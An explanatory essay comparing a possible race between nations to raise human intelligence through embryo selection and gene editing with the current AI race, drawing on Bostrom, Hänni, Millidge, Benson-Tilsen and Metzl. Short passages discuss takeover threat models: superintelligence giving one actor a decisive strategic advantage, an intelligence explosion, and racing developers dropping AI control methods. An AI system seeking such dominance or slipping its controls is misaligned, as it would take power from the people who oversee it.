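# How a race between nations to enhance human intelligence would differ from an AI race

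## What the two races would be about

In an enhancement race, states would compete to raise the intelligence of their populations, or of a chosen group, by biological means, mainly by selecting or editing embryos. In an artificial intelligence (AI) race, states and companies compete to build the most capable AI systems first. A government might enter either race because science, industry and armies all depend on intelligence. But enhancement produces people, who need about two decades to grow up and then decide for themselves where to live and what to work on, while AI development produces software that its owner can copy in hours.

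Only the AI race is under way. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence of a government program to raise citizens' intelligence through genetics. Most of the people advancing the technology are founders of American startups, and their products fall far short of what a national program would need.

### The biological methods

Intelligence, as tests measure it, is partly heritable, but no single gene accounts for much of it. Thousands of genetic variants each nudge it up or down by a tiny amount. Geneticists therefore work with a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects:

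$$S = \sum_i \beta_i g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the number of copies of variant $i$ that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and $\beta_i$ is the estimated effect of one copy. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing DNA with test results in very large groups of people. The score is often a poor forecast for any single person, because it leaves out upbringing and every variant that researchers have not yet linked to the trait.

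Embryo selection applies such a score during in vitro fertilization (IVF). A clinic collects several eggs, fertilizes them in the laboratory, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. Staff then rank the embryos by score and transfer the top one to the womb, moving down the list if it does not lead to a birth. The clinic does not alter any DNA. The gain is limited because the clinic can only choose from a small number of embryos, each of which the parents could have conceived anyway. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen calculated a ceiling of 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos.

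The American company Nucleus Genomics already advertises embryo screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, along with predictions of height, eye color and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Steve Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the competing firm Genomic Prediction, has described the appeal in terms of a test that triples a child's chance of getting into MIT. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote his remark as a warning in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* and consider the technology dangerously underregulated.

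The product may not do what buyers hope. Older genetic tests look for a large, specific cause, such as the extra chromosome behind Down syndrome, and can find it reliably from the tenth week of pregnancy. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) compares that record with the startups' promises of smarter children. Professional organizations have called those promises premature and reckless, and scientists are divided over them.

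Germline editing goes further by changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so that the child carries the change and can pass it on to its descendants. The best-known tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen spot. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Research on embryos has continued since. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University changed two sites in the DNA of single-cell human embryos by base editing, a technique meant to avoid the damage that CRISPR had caused in earlier attempts. None of the embryos was carried to term. Alexis Komor,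 a pioneer of genome editing, nonetheless called the work a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo scores, supports the research.

Several startups want to take embryo editing into the clinic. Undark (2026) names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 after its founders quarrelled. Cathy Tie, one of those founders, had first launched it as "Manhattan Project", a name that recalls the race to build the atomic bomb, although Tie's stated mission was to end genetic disease. Tie has since founded Origin Genomics, which is testing its method of gene repair on cells in New York and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, as Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. US regulations prohibit editing embryos that could become babies. NPR (2025) reported that some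 observers thought this could change, because the Trump administration favoured deregulation and supported IVF.

All of this concerns disease, and raising intelligence would be much harder. A disease caused by one faulty gene may need only one correction, but a noticeable rise in intelligence would need a great many, and the editors would have to know which variants cause the difference and which merely tend to sit near the ones that do. Embryo selection doesn't need that knowledge, because a marker that correlates with the trait is good enough for ranking embryos. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considered a related approach called "spell-checking", which would remove the mutations that every human genome has accumulated. *SRG 4* (2014), a reading-group summary of the book, outlines the idea. Nobody has tried that in people either.

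In vitro gametogenesis means making eggs or sperm from ordinary cells, such as skin cells, in the laboratory. IVF yields few embryos to select from because the clinic can collect only so many eggs at a time, and laboratory-made eggs would remove that limit. Researchers have bred mice this way, but for humans the method remains a prospect. *Techno-natalism* (2025), an article on the geopolitics of reproductive technology, lists it with artificial wombs as a future technique.

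Iterated embryo selection would build on it. Laboratory staff would score a batch of embryos, keep the best, derive stem cells from them and turn those into eggs and sperm. They would combine these to make new embryos, genetically the children of the first batch, and repeat the process. Several generations of selection could then pass in a few years or less without anyone being born in between. Bostrom thought that such genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. This is the most powerful method on the list and the furthest from use, since it depends on human in vitro gametogenesis working well and repeatedly. Even if that worked, the people it produced would start life as newborn babies.

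That delay explains the interest in methods that would work on adults, such as brain implants. Bostrom doubted that implants would lead to superintelligence, because surgery is risky, eyes and ears already move information into the brain very well, and the brain itself is probably the bottleneck. He was also unimpressed by drugs. But he made these judgments twelve years ago, and his standard was superintelligence. A government that wanted a modest advantage for its existing scientists would set a lower standard. Gene editing in adults is the most speculative of the faster routes. It would have to reach a large share of the brain's cells and change many sites in each, and some of the relevant variants presumably act while the brain is still growing.

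### What the AI race is for

AI developers compete first over capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks their systems can do. Their further goals are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass the best humans in nearly every field.

A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training a model is very expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them can run the model. The weights are therefore both the product of the race and something a rival might steal. Computing power is also worth holding, because developers need huge quantities of specialized chips to train a model and more to run many copies of it, and a data center can't be copied like a file.

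An AI race could also be about AI that helps to build its successors. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume that superintelligence is coming and ask what governments should want. In their scenario, cheap machines can replace almost all human labor, including scientific research. Early superintelligent systems quickly build better ones, which may lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement speeds up the next. Economic growth might rise by orders of magnitude. If anything like this is right, a small early lead could grow by itself.

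Biology has a version of the same loop. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one reader applied the mathematician I. J. Good's classic argument for an intelligence explosion to people instead of machines. In this version, a person who surpassed everyone at every intellectual task would also surpass everyone at improving people, and could produce still better ones. Another participant objected that such a person would still lack the time and memory to become expert in every field. The objection seems right, but it applies less to software, because a developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies on different problems at once. The biological loop is also slow, because each cycle requires a new generation to grow up.

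### Leads, prizes and stability

In an AI race, people usually count the front runner's lead over its nearest rival in months. In an enhancement race, the lead would consist of differences between cohorts, each made up of everyone born in one country in one year. A country that started ten years early would have ten enhanced cohorts before its rival had any.

A winner-take-all prize goes entirely, or almost entirely, to whoever finishes first. Patents work roughly like this, but most economic contests do not. A country with the world's second-best universities, for example, still benefits greatly from them. The closer a race is to winner-take-all, the more a competitor will risk to avoid coming second.

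A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A company could capture a whole market without gaining this kind of lead, because it might still be unable to coerce a single government. Much of the fear around the AI race is that superintelligence could give such an advantage to the first state or company to build it.

A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, or seem to, and they respond in kind. All of them can end up worse off even though none wanted a conflict. Reproductive medicine could plausibly create such a dilemma. According to *Techno-natalism*, reproductive technology already accounts for around 6–7% of births in Israel and Denmark. Suppose a country with clinics on that scale, worried about a shrinking workforce, began to subsidize scoring embryos for intelligence. A hostile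 neighbor might see this as the start of a bid for scientific superiority, even if the government thought of it as population policy.

A competition is stabilizing if it gives no side strong reason to strike first, to rush or to drop safeguards. A state has reason to strike first if it expects a rival to become unbeatable soon and can still prevent it. A state may rush simply because it fears falling behind, with no thought of attack. Bostrom and colleagues describe how AI developers competing to be first might spend less on safety research, refuse delays for installing and testing control methods, and avoid any control method that uses a lot of computing power or makes the system perform worse. A competition can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, two states might hurry untested embryo editing into their clinics, terribly harming the children, without either having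 any reason to attack the other.

Bostrom and colleagues also use "stabilize" in a different sense. They suggest that where global coordination is failing, it might be preferable for some actor to hold a decisive strategic advantage and use it to "stabilize the world", for example by centralizing control of a dangerous technology. That kind of stability comes from having no serious rivals left, whereas the question about enhancement is whether states that remain rivals could compete without driving each other into recklessness.

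### Where the question comes from

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (*Global Policy*, 2014), Shulman and Bostrom examined whether selecting embryos for intelligence was feasible, how long it would take and how it might affect society. They concluded that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the following fifty years, with larger effects building up over generations, and that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could amplify these effects enormously.

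They also wrote that the adoption of genetic selection may significantly influence national competitiveness. The preprint's abstract, as reproduced in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), describes human capital (the skills and abilities of a population) as "a key determinant of personal and national outcomes". The journal version narrows this to economic outcomes. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an AI safety organization where Shulman had been a research fellow.

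Competitiveness becomes a race only when governments act because their rivals are acting, and speed up when their rivals do. Differences in school quality affect countries' competitiveness, but nobody mobilizes over them. Other writers describe how enhancement could lead to a race. Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetic Enhancement as Mutually Assured Destruction* contains the claim that once one country starts, others will immediately try to keep pace, as they did with nuclear warheads. Quartz's *The designer baby debate could start a war* imagines the troubles of a country that tries to stay out. The incentive would probably be strongest where people are the main national resource, a point that *Liberal Eugenics (New Eugenics)*, a post about Singapore, makes about both economic growth and military strength.

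Governments have not behaved this way so far. As of 2026, they have mostly banned enhancement, failed to regulate it, or paid for fertility treatment in the hope of more births. A small secret program could exist without outsiders knowing.

There are three views of a possible race to enhance human intelligence. The first is that it would be steadier than an AI race, because results would come slowly and no single breakthrough would give anyone control. The second is that it would still be dangerous, because slow results would do little to reassure a government that believes it is falling behind for a generation. The third is that the race matters little, because AI will surpass human abilities before enhancement has much effect. Children conceived under a program that began in 2027 would reach their early twenties around 2050, and many forecasters expect AI to outdo the best human researchers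 well before then.

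## The case that competition in enhancement would be steadier

The arguments for a steadier enhancement race come mostly from a related debate about whether humanity would be safer building machines smarter than people or making people smarter. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in an essay that the biological route is scarier. Kaarel Hänni, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting a powerful AI to act on good values), disagreed in a reply on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. The reply, *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, deliberately lists only the advantages of the human route. Hänni wants to ban AGI and spend at least the next hundred years raising human abilities instead.

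Rivalry between states hardly comes up in the list, but many of its entries concern who would hold power and how quickly power could shift. Governments have the same concerns about their rivals.

### Power without a single laboratory

Hänni argues that "monopolies are much more natural in the AI case than in the biofoom case", a biofoom being a runaway rise in ability through biology. A company can keep the weights of its AI private, so once that AI begins to improve its successors, the company can keep each improvement to itself. Hänni expects that without strict regulation only one laboratory would end up mattering. No one could control enhanced people in that way, because they would grow up in different families, schools, communities and nations. Those who became geneticists and improved the enhancement methods would be working in many places at once.

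An enhancement race would give states less reason to strike first than an AI race would. In an AI race, a state that believes a rival's laboratory is months from a decisive breakthrough can bomb the building, sabotage the network or steal the model's weights. Once enhanced children are born, their country's advantage is spread across thousands of households. A saboteur could still attack the clinics, but that would prevent only a year or two of enhanced births and would not affect the children already born.

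Enhanced people would also be expensive, because each would need a pregnancy, a childhood, an education and about as much food as anyone else. After AGI, a developer could spend almost nothing to copy an AI worker more capable than any human. Hänni therefore expects someone with an IQ of 100, the present average, to remain employable for much longer in a world of enhanced humans than in a world with AGI. Likewise, a country that fell behind in enhancement would still have workers whose labor was worth buying, as countries with weak universities do now. Coming second would hurt, but the contest would be much less winner-take-all, so the runner-up would have less reason to gamble.

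Enhanced people would also join existing institutions, and Hänni thinks they would find these useful enough to maintain. Legal protections would overlap, so that a law that stops swindlers from talking the parents of an IVF-born genius out of their property would also protect the Amish. Enhanced and unenhanced people would need roughly the same air, water and temperature, while software could do without a livable planet.

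All this works better inside a country than between countries, since no state has to extend its laws to its neighbors. Hänni imagines a scenario in which enhanced people found their own state, seal it under a dome and kill everyone outside, by pollution or by force. Hänni calls this very bad but values that it would still be a human future. That may console someone comparing possible futures for the species, but not the people in the neighboring state. A person could accept all of Hänni's reasons for preferring enhanced humans to AGI and still expect enhanced countries to fight.

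### Change at the speed of law

Governments would find it easier to keep up with enhancement than with AI. A parliament may need years to pass a law, and AI developers can release several models in that time. Enhanced children would grow up slowly enough for lawmakers to observe the first of them in school, debate what they saw and change the rules before most of the effects arrived. Hänni adds that voters and politicians have much better intuitions about millions of human Einsteins than about a crowd of AIs, because people have long experience of raising children.

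The same delay would help diplomats. They could negotiate an agreement on embryo selection while the children it concerned were still learning to read, whereas an agreement on AI might cover models that developers had already replaced. Governments could also waste the extra time. Their record on enhancement so far is a mixture of bans, neglect and fertility subsidies, which is a poor guide to how they would behave if they faced a rival.

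### A continuum of abilities

One participant in the LessWrong discussion asked about the future described in historian Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus*, in which a very smart group of humans separates from the rest. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on raising human intelligence by biological means, replied that such a split would probably be quite bad but seemed unlikely for at least a few generations. Benson-Tilsen was discussing reprogenetics, the use of genetics and reproductive technology to let parents influence their future children's genomes.

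Benson-Tilsen expects uptake to happen in small steps over years. He also expects it to be fairly visible, because "science generally isn't very secretive" and outsiders would notice if many clinics offered a service or one company raised huge sums. The technology would improve gradually, and older versions would keep spreading while the newest was still rare. Parents would also use it differently, with some only reducing their children's risk of disease, some adding a few IQ points, and some adding as many as they could get.

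Parents could also shift the odds without being able to choose a precise result, and the range of likely outcomes would stay wide. Benson-Tilsen estimates that the genetic effects that can currently be used account for roughly 20% of what determines IQ. The rest comes from genetic effects too small, rare or entangled to use, and from causes outside the genome, including chance events in the womb, culture and a person's own decisions about what to become. So Benson-Tilsen expects a broad continuum of abilities in which people could not form separate castes even if they wanted to.

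Benson-Tilsen concedes that this last point may need numbers to have much force. A rough calculation is possible. Test designers scale IQ so that its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. Suppose that enhancement raises a group's average by $d$ points and, in doing so, removes all of the usable 20% of the variation. The enhanced group would still have a standard deviation of $15\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 13.4 points. If both groups follow a bell curve, the probability that a random unenhanced person outscores a random enhanced one is

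$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{-d}{\sqrt{15^2 + 13.4^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A gain of 15 points gives a probability of about 23%, a gain of 30 points about 7%, and a gain of 50 points less than 1%.

So the leftover variation blurs the line between groups when gains are modest, but does very little when they are large. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) describes a gain of 30 or 50 points as strong. With methods that powerful, the continuum would have to come almost entirely from parents making different choices and from weaker methods staying in use.

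For countries, the calculation is mildly reassuring when the gains are small. If every child in a rival's cohort had gained nine IQ points, the ceiling Gwern Branwen calculated for choosing the best of ten embryos, an unenhanced child from the other country would still score higher in about a third of random pairings. A government might not feel reassured, since even a small rise in the average multiplies the number of exceptionally able people.

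### Why the gains would level off

Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to reach a ceiling fairly quickly and stay there for at least some decades. Reprogenetics reuses gene variants that evolution has already produced for building capable brains. Hänni similarly argues that the present gene pool contains a finite and not especially large number of "genetic ideas." Selection and editing can combine more of the helpful variants in one person than chance would. Once a child has most of them, further progress requires writing new DNA that makes a brain learn in some better way. Nobody knows how to do that, since genes shape the mind only indirectly, by steering how a brain grows.

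Other limits could also make competition in enhancement steadier. Hänni notes that brain volume is hard to increase, while an AI developer can add more chips. Experiments on people would be expensive, and many would be immoral or illegal. Brain implants might eventually get past the genetic ceiling, but Benson-Tilsen guesses that they too could take decades or longer to affect general intelligence.

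A ceiling on enhancement would calm a race because the leader would slow down on reaching it while the others kept improving. The gap would close even if the leader never made a mistake. This is less reassuring if the ceiling is very high, as it could be if Bostrom was right about iterated embryo selection. A country could then fall far behind before its rival reached the ceiling, and it would need at least one more generation to catch up.

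### Millidge's objection

Millidge denies that enhanced humans would be safer than AI, because AI is easier to control. Developers can read much of an AI's reasoning, choose what it learns from, pause it, return it to an earlier version and edit its weights. They can also run different experiments on copies of it and, once they trust a version, copy it as often as they like. Nobody can do any of this with a person. Enhanced people would all differ from one another, so society would have to get each of them right separately. Each test of how a genetic choice affects character would take about twenty years.

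Human motives are also well known, and Millidge finds them discouraging. People want power, pleasure and status. Some are very good at deceiving others, and wealth or power often corrupts people who began with decent intentions. Millidge concludes that enhancement has a "deeper and more intractable alignment problem" than AI does. Its only advantage, in Millidge's view, is that it would come much later and leave more time to prepare.

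Hänni's main answer is that what someone values depends, more or less smoothly, on what kind of being they are. Present-day humans raised in present-day societies have fairly good values, so somewhat modified humans raised in somewhat modified societies should too. An AI built largely from scratch would be much less similar to present-day humans. Millidge had already argued against this view, on the grounds that the morals people care about most come from culture and language, which AI systems can learn from text. The disagreement is hard to settle, but Hänni's premise covers only "somewhat modified" people, so the argument is persuasive for a generation of unusually bright children and much weaker for people far outside the known human range.

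One participant in the thread also answered Millidge's question about what society would do if a tenth of a batch of enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. The participant thought a tenth was too high but 1% would be tolerable, since the other enhanced people could deal with the sociopaths. By contrast, AI is so easy to change and copy that a single careless project could ruin things for everyone. The same participant would happily hand over the future to about ten clones of themselves, each two to four standard deviations higher in health and intelligence, with different edits in each so that they wouldn't all share a flaw. Another participant worried that more intelligence might bring more self-deception, but withdrew the point after looking for a supporting paper and learning that its finding had not replicated.

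Millidge's objections differ greatly in how much they matter for rivalry between states. The inability to inspect enhanced people is mainly a problem of trust within a society. A developer's ability to read its own model's reasoning doesn't help a rival government that lacks access to the model, and governments have never been able to read the minds of foreign scientists. Corruptible motives are also mostly a problem of trust within a society, although an enhanced general or head of state could be as ambitious as any in history and more capable of achieving those ambitions.

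The fact that people can't be copied supports the case for steadiness. A government with one brilliant codebreaker could not have ten thousand within a week. It might not even keep the one, who could emigrate, refuse to work on weapons or choose another career. Millidge worries about the lack of control over enhanced people, but their own government would lack much of that control too. Other countries would have less to fear from a lead that it couldn't easily use against them.

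Enhancement can't be undone in people who already have it, which is a reason to expect a less steady competition, and for states this may be Millidge's most important point. Two governments that agreed to end an AI race could shut down their most advanced models and, in principle, delete them, but an agreement to end an enhancement race could only prevent further enhancement. The enhanced people already born would keep their abilities and pass some of them on to their children. A treaty would therefore preserve the leader's advantage for a lifetime or longer, and the country behind would have a reason to catch up before signing.

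### An analogy with Sputnik

There has been no enhancement race to study, but the American response to Sputnik offers an analogy. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans concluded that Soviet schools were producing better scientists. Congress's response included the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The law was a move against a hostile power, as its title made plain, but it worked by educating people. It gave the Soviet Union no reason to attack, and Americans would have gained from it whatever the Soviet Union did next. Supporters of the steadier view could hope that competition in enhancement would be similar.

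The analogy between enhancement and the contest in schooling after Sputnik fails in important ways. The contest in schooling ran alongside a dangerous contest in weapons, as the United States sped up its missile program and politicians warned of a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist. Education also produces results much sooner, because a graduate student can be useful within a few years. And a government that regrets a fellowship program can close it, but ending an enhancement program would not undo the genetic changes to children who had no say, or to their descendants.

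### What the case assumes

The case for steadiness assumes that enhancement pays off slowly, that rivals can see it happening, that the gains spread across many families, and that access is wide. A method that worked on adults would undermine the first assumption, since a government could then enhance the scientists or officers it already had. Benson-Tilsen's argument about visibility applies to technology in use at scale, with many clinics and large investments, and much less to a small program that a state wants to hide.

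The gains might not disperse either. Hänni pictures enhanced children growing up in ordinary families, but Millidge pictures in vitro gametogenesis and artificial wombs together producing enhanced people by the million. A state that ran such a system and raised the children in its own schools could keep much more control over them than Hänni allows. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes related possible harms. A large early cohort might form a cohesive community that shares the same mistakes and checks its members' flaws less, while society places too much confidence in it. Regimes willing to force enhancement on people might also force the enhanced to do other things, such as AGI research.

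Benson-Tilsen's most explicit assumption is wide access. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that a technology that empowers everyone also strengthens the moral majority that restrains dangerous people, while a minority might capture a technology that only a few can get and escape regulation. Benson-Tilsen guesses that strong reprogenetics could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000 per embryo, and favors openly published research and general vouchers that would leave the genetic choices to parents. *The principle of genomic liberty* would make parental choice a political right, including a very strong right not to intervene in a child's genome, so a government that respected it could subsidize enhancement but not order it.

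These proposals concern access within a country. No comparable majority exists to restrain a whole state, and cheap clinics in one country do little for its rivals unless foreigners can use them or learn the methods. A government that believed it was in a race would have a reason to keep its best methods from other countries.

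## The case that it would still be dangerous

Slow results would stabilize an enhancement race only if governments were willing to wait for them. Jamie Metzl, a foreign-policy writer and former staff member of the US National Security Council, doubts they would be. In *Brave New World War*, a 2008 essay in the journal *Democracy*, he imagined a country that bred soldiers who needed only an hour of sleep a night, and asked whether other countries would wait 30 years to see the results before starting their own programs. A country that waited and then regretted it would be 30 birth cohorts behind.

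### A country that opts out

Metzl developed the argument in his 2019 book *Hacking Darwin*, which Quartz excerpted. He asks the reader to imagine leading a country that has banned embryo selection and any genetic alteration of eggs, sperm and embryos.

The leader would first have trouble enforcing a ban at home. A free country can't stop its citizens from going abroad for treatment, so it would have to control who comes in. Officials would test the DNA of everyone at the border, though they would have little hope of recognizing an enhanced person. They would also give pregnancy tests to women of fertile age, then use blood tests and perhaps polygraphs to find those carrying altered embryos. Punishment would be harder still. Exiling an enhanced person would achieve nothing if their children stayed, so the state would have to exile or imprison the children too, or forbid them to reproduce.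 Metzl concludes that a progressive country could defend its ban only by building a police state.

That conclusion follows only if the ban is meant to keep altered genes out of the population. A government that wants to protect children from an unsafe procedure has a much easier task, because it can prosecute its own doctors and tolerate some parents going abroad. Many countries that forbid surrogacy have tolerated couples who go abroad for it. But governments sometimes try to stop people from doing this. In 1992 Ireland's attorney general obtained a court order to stop a 14-year-old rape victim from traveling to England for an abortion. The Supreme Court lifted the order, and voters added the freedom to travel to the constitution later that year. Italy, however, made it a crime in 2024 for its citizens to use surrogates abroad.

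The leader's second problem is what to do about countries that carry on enhancing, and Metzl describes three choices. The first is to accept decline, with a less healthy population and fewer outstanding people, and hope that enhancement proves more dangerous than its supporters expected. The second is to give in. Talented people emigrate, parents hear about foreign children's IQ scores, and generals worry about their future soldiers, until the government holds a referendum and opts in.

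The third choice is to stop everyone else, because altered genes will spread across borders whatever any one country decides. Metzl thinks persuasion would have little chance with countries enthusiastic about the technology. A treaty would also be hard to get, since most leaders agree that climate change is a threat and still haven't produced an enforceable agreement on it. That leaves sanctions and then force. Metzl pictures a Central Asian country that has become a hub for aggressive enhancement, where foreign parents send frozen eggs and sperm or skin samples. He points out that an estimated 170 countries were invaded during the twentieth century, often for weaker reasons. He also wonders whether the United States and China, which threaten each other over reefs in the South China Sea, would risk as much over the future of the species.

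The number of invasions shows that governments go to war for many reasons, but it is poor evidence that they would do so over human enhancement. Genetically modified crops are a closer precedent, and Metzl uses them to show how deeply countries can disagree about altered genes. The United States took its complaint against Europe to the World Trade Organization, and neither side used military force. Metzl expects much stronger feelings about altered people, and he is probably right. Even so, sanctions against a small hub seem much more likely than a war between great powers.

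### Warheads and rival ethics

The comparison with nuclear weapons that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces also comes from Metzl's 2008 essay, where he recalls that the nuclear powers built more than 30,000 warheads and came close to war more than once. The comparison is good on one point, that rivals can keep matching each other long after it has stopped making sense. It is weaker on the danger of sudden catastrophe, because a warhead can destroy a city within the hour and is mainly used to threaten, while an educated and healthy citizen is valuable even to a country with no enemies.

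Metzl also describes a "genetic Sputnik moment", in which China produces people with a greater capacity for innovation and other governments find the shift in power intolerable. American schools and universities gained from the original Sputnik scare, but Metzl thinks a genetic one could end in armed intervention.

In *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (The New Atlantis, 2025), Bill Drexel expects AI to make genomes much easier to read and rewrite, and Western countries to then lose their historic control over the norms of bioethics. He thinks China, a totalitarian state with very different ethical standards, would have at least an equal say in how the world uses genetic engineering. As evidence of China's ambition, he cites its 2021 five-year plan, which included the goal of improving the "quality of the birth population", and a project on the genetics of IQ run by BGI, the country's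 leading genomics company. He also cites what the state has already done to its citizens, including forced abortions and sterilizations under the one-child policy.

Chinese law, however, restricts heritable gene editing. A court imprisoned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies, and the government later made implanting edited embryos a crime, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. It has since barred clinical research on germline editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*. Drexel mentions He's imprisonment but gives more weight to the initial praise from the *People's Daily*, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the experiment a "splendid triumph". Still, a race can start even if China has no enhancement program, as long as American officials believe it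 has one, and China's record of coercion and secrecy will make it hard to persuade them otherwise.

### Why both might enhance when neither wants to

Metzl fears that countries would compete to enhance even while recognizing the dangers, and so end up with an outcome that none of them wanted. A simple game shows when that happens. Two similar states, A and B, each decide whether to enhance. Four quantities matter, and the numbers here are invented for illustration:

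- $b = 2$ is the benefit to a state's own people, whatever its rival does.
- $c = 4$ is the cost, including money, harm to children and social conflict.
- $r = 3$ is what a state gains at its rival's expense if it alone enhances. The rival loses the same amount.
- $s = 0$ is the spillover, meaning the benefit a state gets from its rival's enhanced people, for example through their medicines and published science.

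A state that enhances alone gets $b - c + r$, and its rival gets $s - r$. If both enhance, the relative gains cancel out and each gets $b - c + s$. If neither does, each gets 0. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B refrains | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −3, +1 |
| A enhances | +1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B refrains, A does better by enhancing (+1 instead of 0). If B enhances, A again does better by enhancing (−2 instead of −3). B reasons the same way, so both enhance and end up at −2, although both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here whenever

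$$s < c - b < r$$

Enhancement must do more harm than good on its own, the advantage over a rival must outweigh that net harm, and the spillover must be too small to make up for it.

Spillovers can change the result in two ways. Suppose first that $s$ rises to 3 and nothing else changes. Each state still enhances whatever the other does, but both now end up at +1, so the race leaves them better off. Then suppose that shared knowledge also shrinks the lone leader's advantage, so that $r$ falls to 1. A state that enhances alone now loses by it, while its rival benefits from the discoveries without enhancing, so each would rather leave enhancement to the other.

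| Case | $r$ | $s$ | One enhances alone (it, its rival) | Both enhance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rivalry, no spillover | 3 | 0 | +1, −3 | −2 each | Both enhance and regret it |
| Strong rivalry, large spillover | 3 | 3 | +1, 0 | +1 each | Both enhance and gain |
| Weak rivalry, large spillover | 1 | 3 | −1, +2 | +1 each | Neither enhances, and both miss a gain |

Military uses of intelligence fit the first row best, because a better weapon doesn't benefit the country it is aimed at. Medicine and basic science are closer to the other two. A real program would produce both kinds of benefit, since a government can't decide at conception whether a child will become a weapons designer or an oncologist.

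The dilemma also disappears if enhancement is worthwhile for a country even without a rival, that is, if $b$ is greater than $c$. Many supporters believe this will be true of mature methods. Rivalry is harmful earlier, while the methods are still so bad that no country would otherwise use them.

As a remedy, Metzl proposed a Genetic Heritage Safeguard Treaty, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Advanced states would share basic science, and in return every member would accept common rules, including a ban on changes that children could inherit. Members that allowed systematic violations could face sanctions. In the game, sharing science raises $s$ and lowers $r$, so the treaty would both forbid racing and weaken the temptation to race. Metzl admits that the treaty would be incredibly difficult to negotiate and would collapse if enforced too aggressively.

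### What haste would do to children and parents

A government that hurried embryo editing into use might not learn of a fault for many years, and could not then undo it.

Testing the embryos first would not solve the problem. An editing tool can change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, or change them in different ways, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. Errors elsewhere in the embryo may therefore go undetected. Undark reports that a 2020 review by the American national academies of sciences and medicine and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a method of checking every cell before implantation.

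Gene-editing tools are improving quickly. In one 2020 experiment with standard CRISPR, nearly nine in ten cells showed evidence of edits in the wrong place, while a recent study of a newer technique, prime editing, found fewer than one unwanted insertion or deletion in every 500 edits. But that study was done in ordinary body cells, and raising intelligence would take many edits. At one error per 500 edits, an embryo with 300 edits would have about a 45% chance of at least one error, if errors occur independently. Most errors might be harmless, but one affecting attention or mental health could stay hidden until the child reached school or adulthood. If a defect first appeared at age 15, a national program would already have exposed 15 cohorts to it, and those people could pass it on to their children.

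Embryo selection is much safer in this respect because it doesn't change the embryo's DNA. Its main hazard is that genetic variants that raise test scores may also raise the risk of something else. A race would be most reckless if governments thought selection was too weak and turned to editing to get ahead.

People in the field already disagree widely about how long the necessary research would take. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. That year three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy estimated that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade". They also called for a ten-year global ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. A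 government afraid of its rivals would be tempted to believe the shorter estimate.

Haste would also put pressure on parents. A government that wanted many enhanced children within a few years could not count on enough volunteers, particularly while women needed hormone injections and surgery to collect their eggs. Romania shows how far a state can go when it treats births as a source of national strength. In 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government banned most abortions to enlarge the population, and in the 1980s it sent doctors into workplaces to examine women for pregnancy. Births almost doubled in the first year, then fell back as women found ways around the law. Thousands of women died after illegal abortions.

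Democracies have coerced people too. Under laws in force from 1935 to 1975, Sweden sterilized about 63,000 people, many of whom were pressured into it. Drexel is right to worry about states with different ethical standards, but a government's standards can also change when it believes the quality of its population is at stake.

### Whether states would race at all

However, most governments have banned the strongest methods. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey of 96 countries' policies, found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted the practice. ISCT's *The likely future of heritable human genome editing* (2025) explains that the main ban in Europe comes from the 1997 Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine. Japan joined the countries with criminal penalties in July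 2026, when its parliament set a maximum of ten years in prison for implanting an edited embryo, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*.

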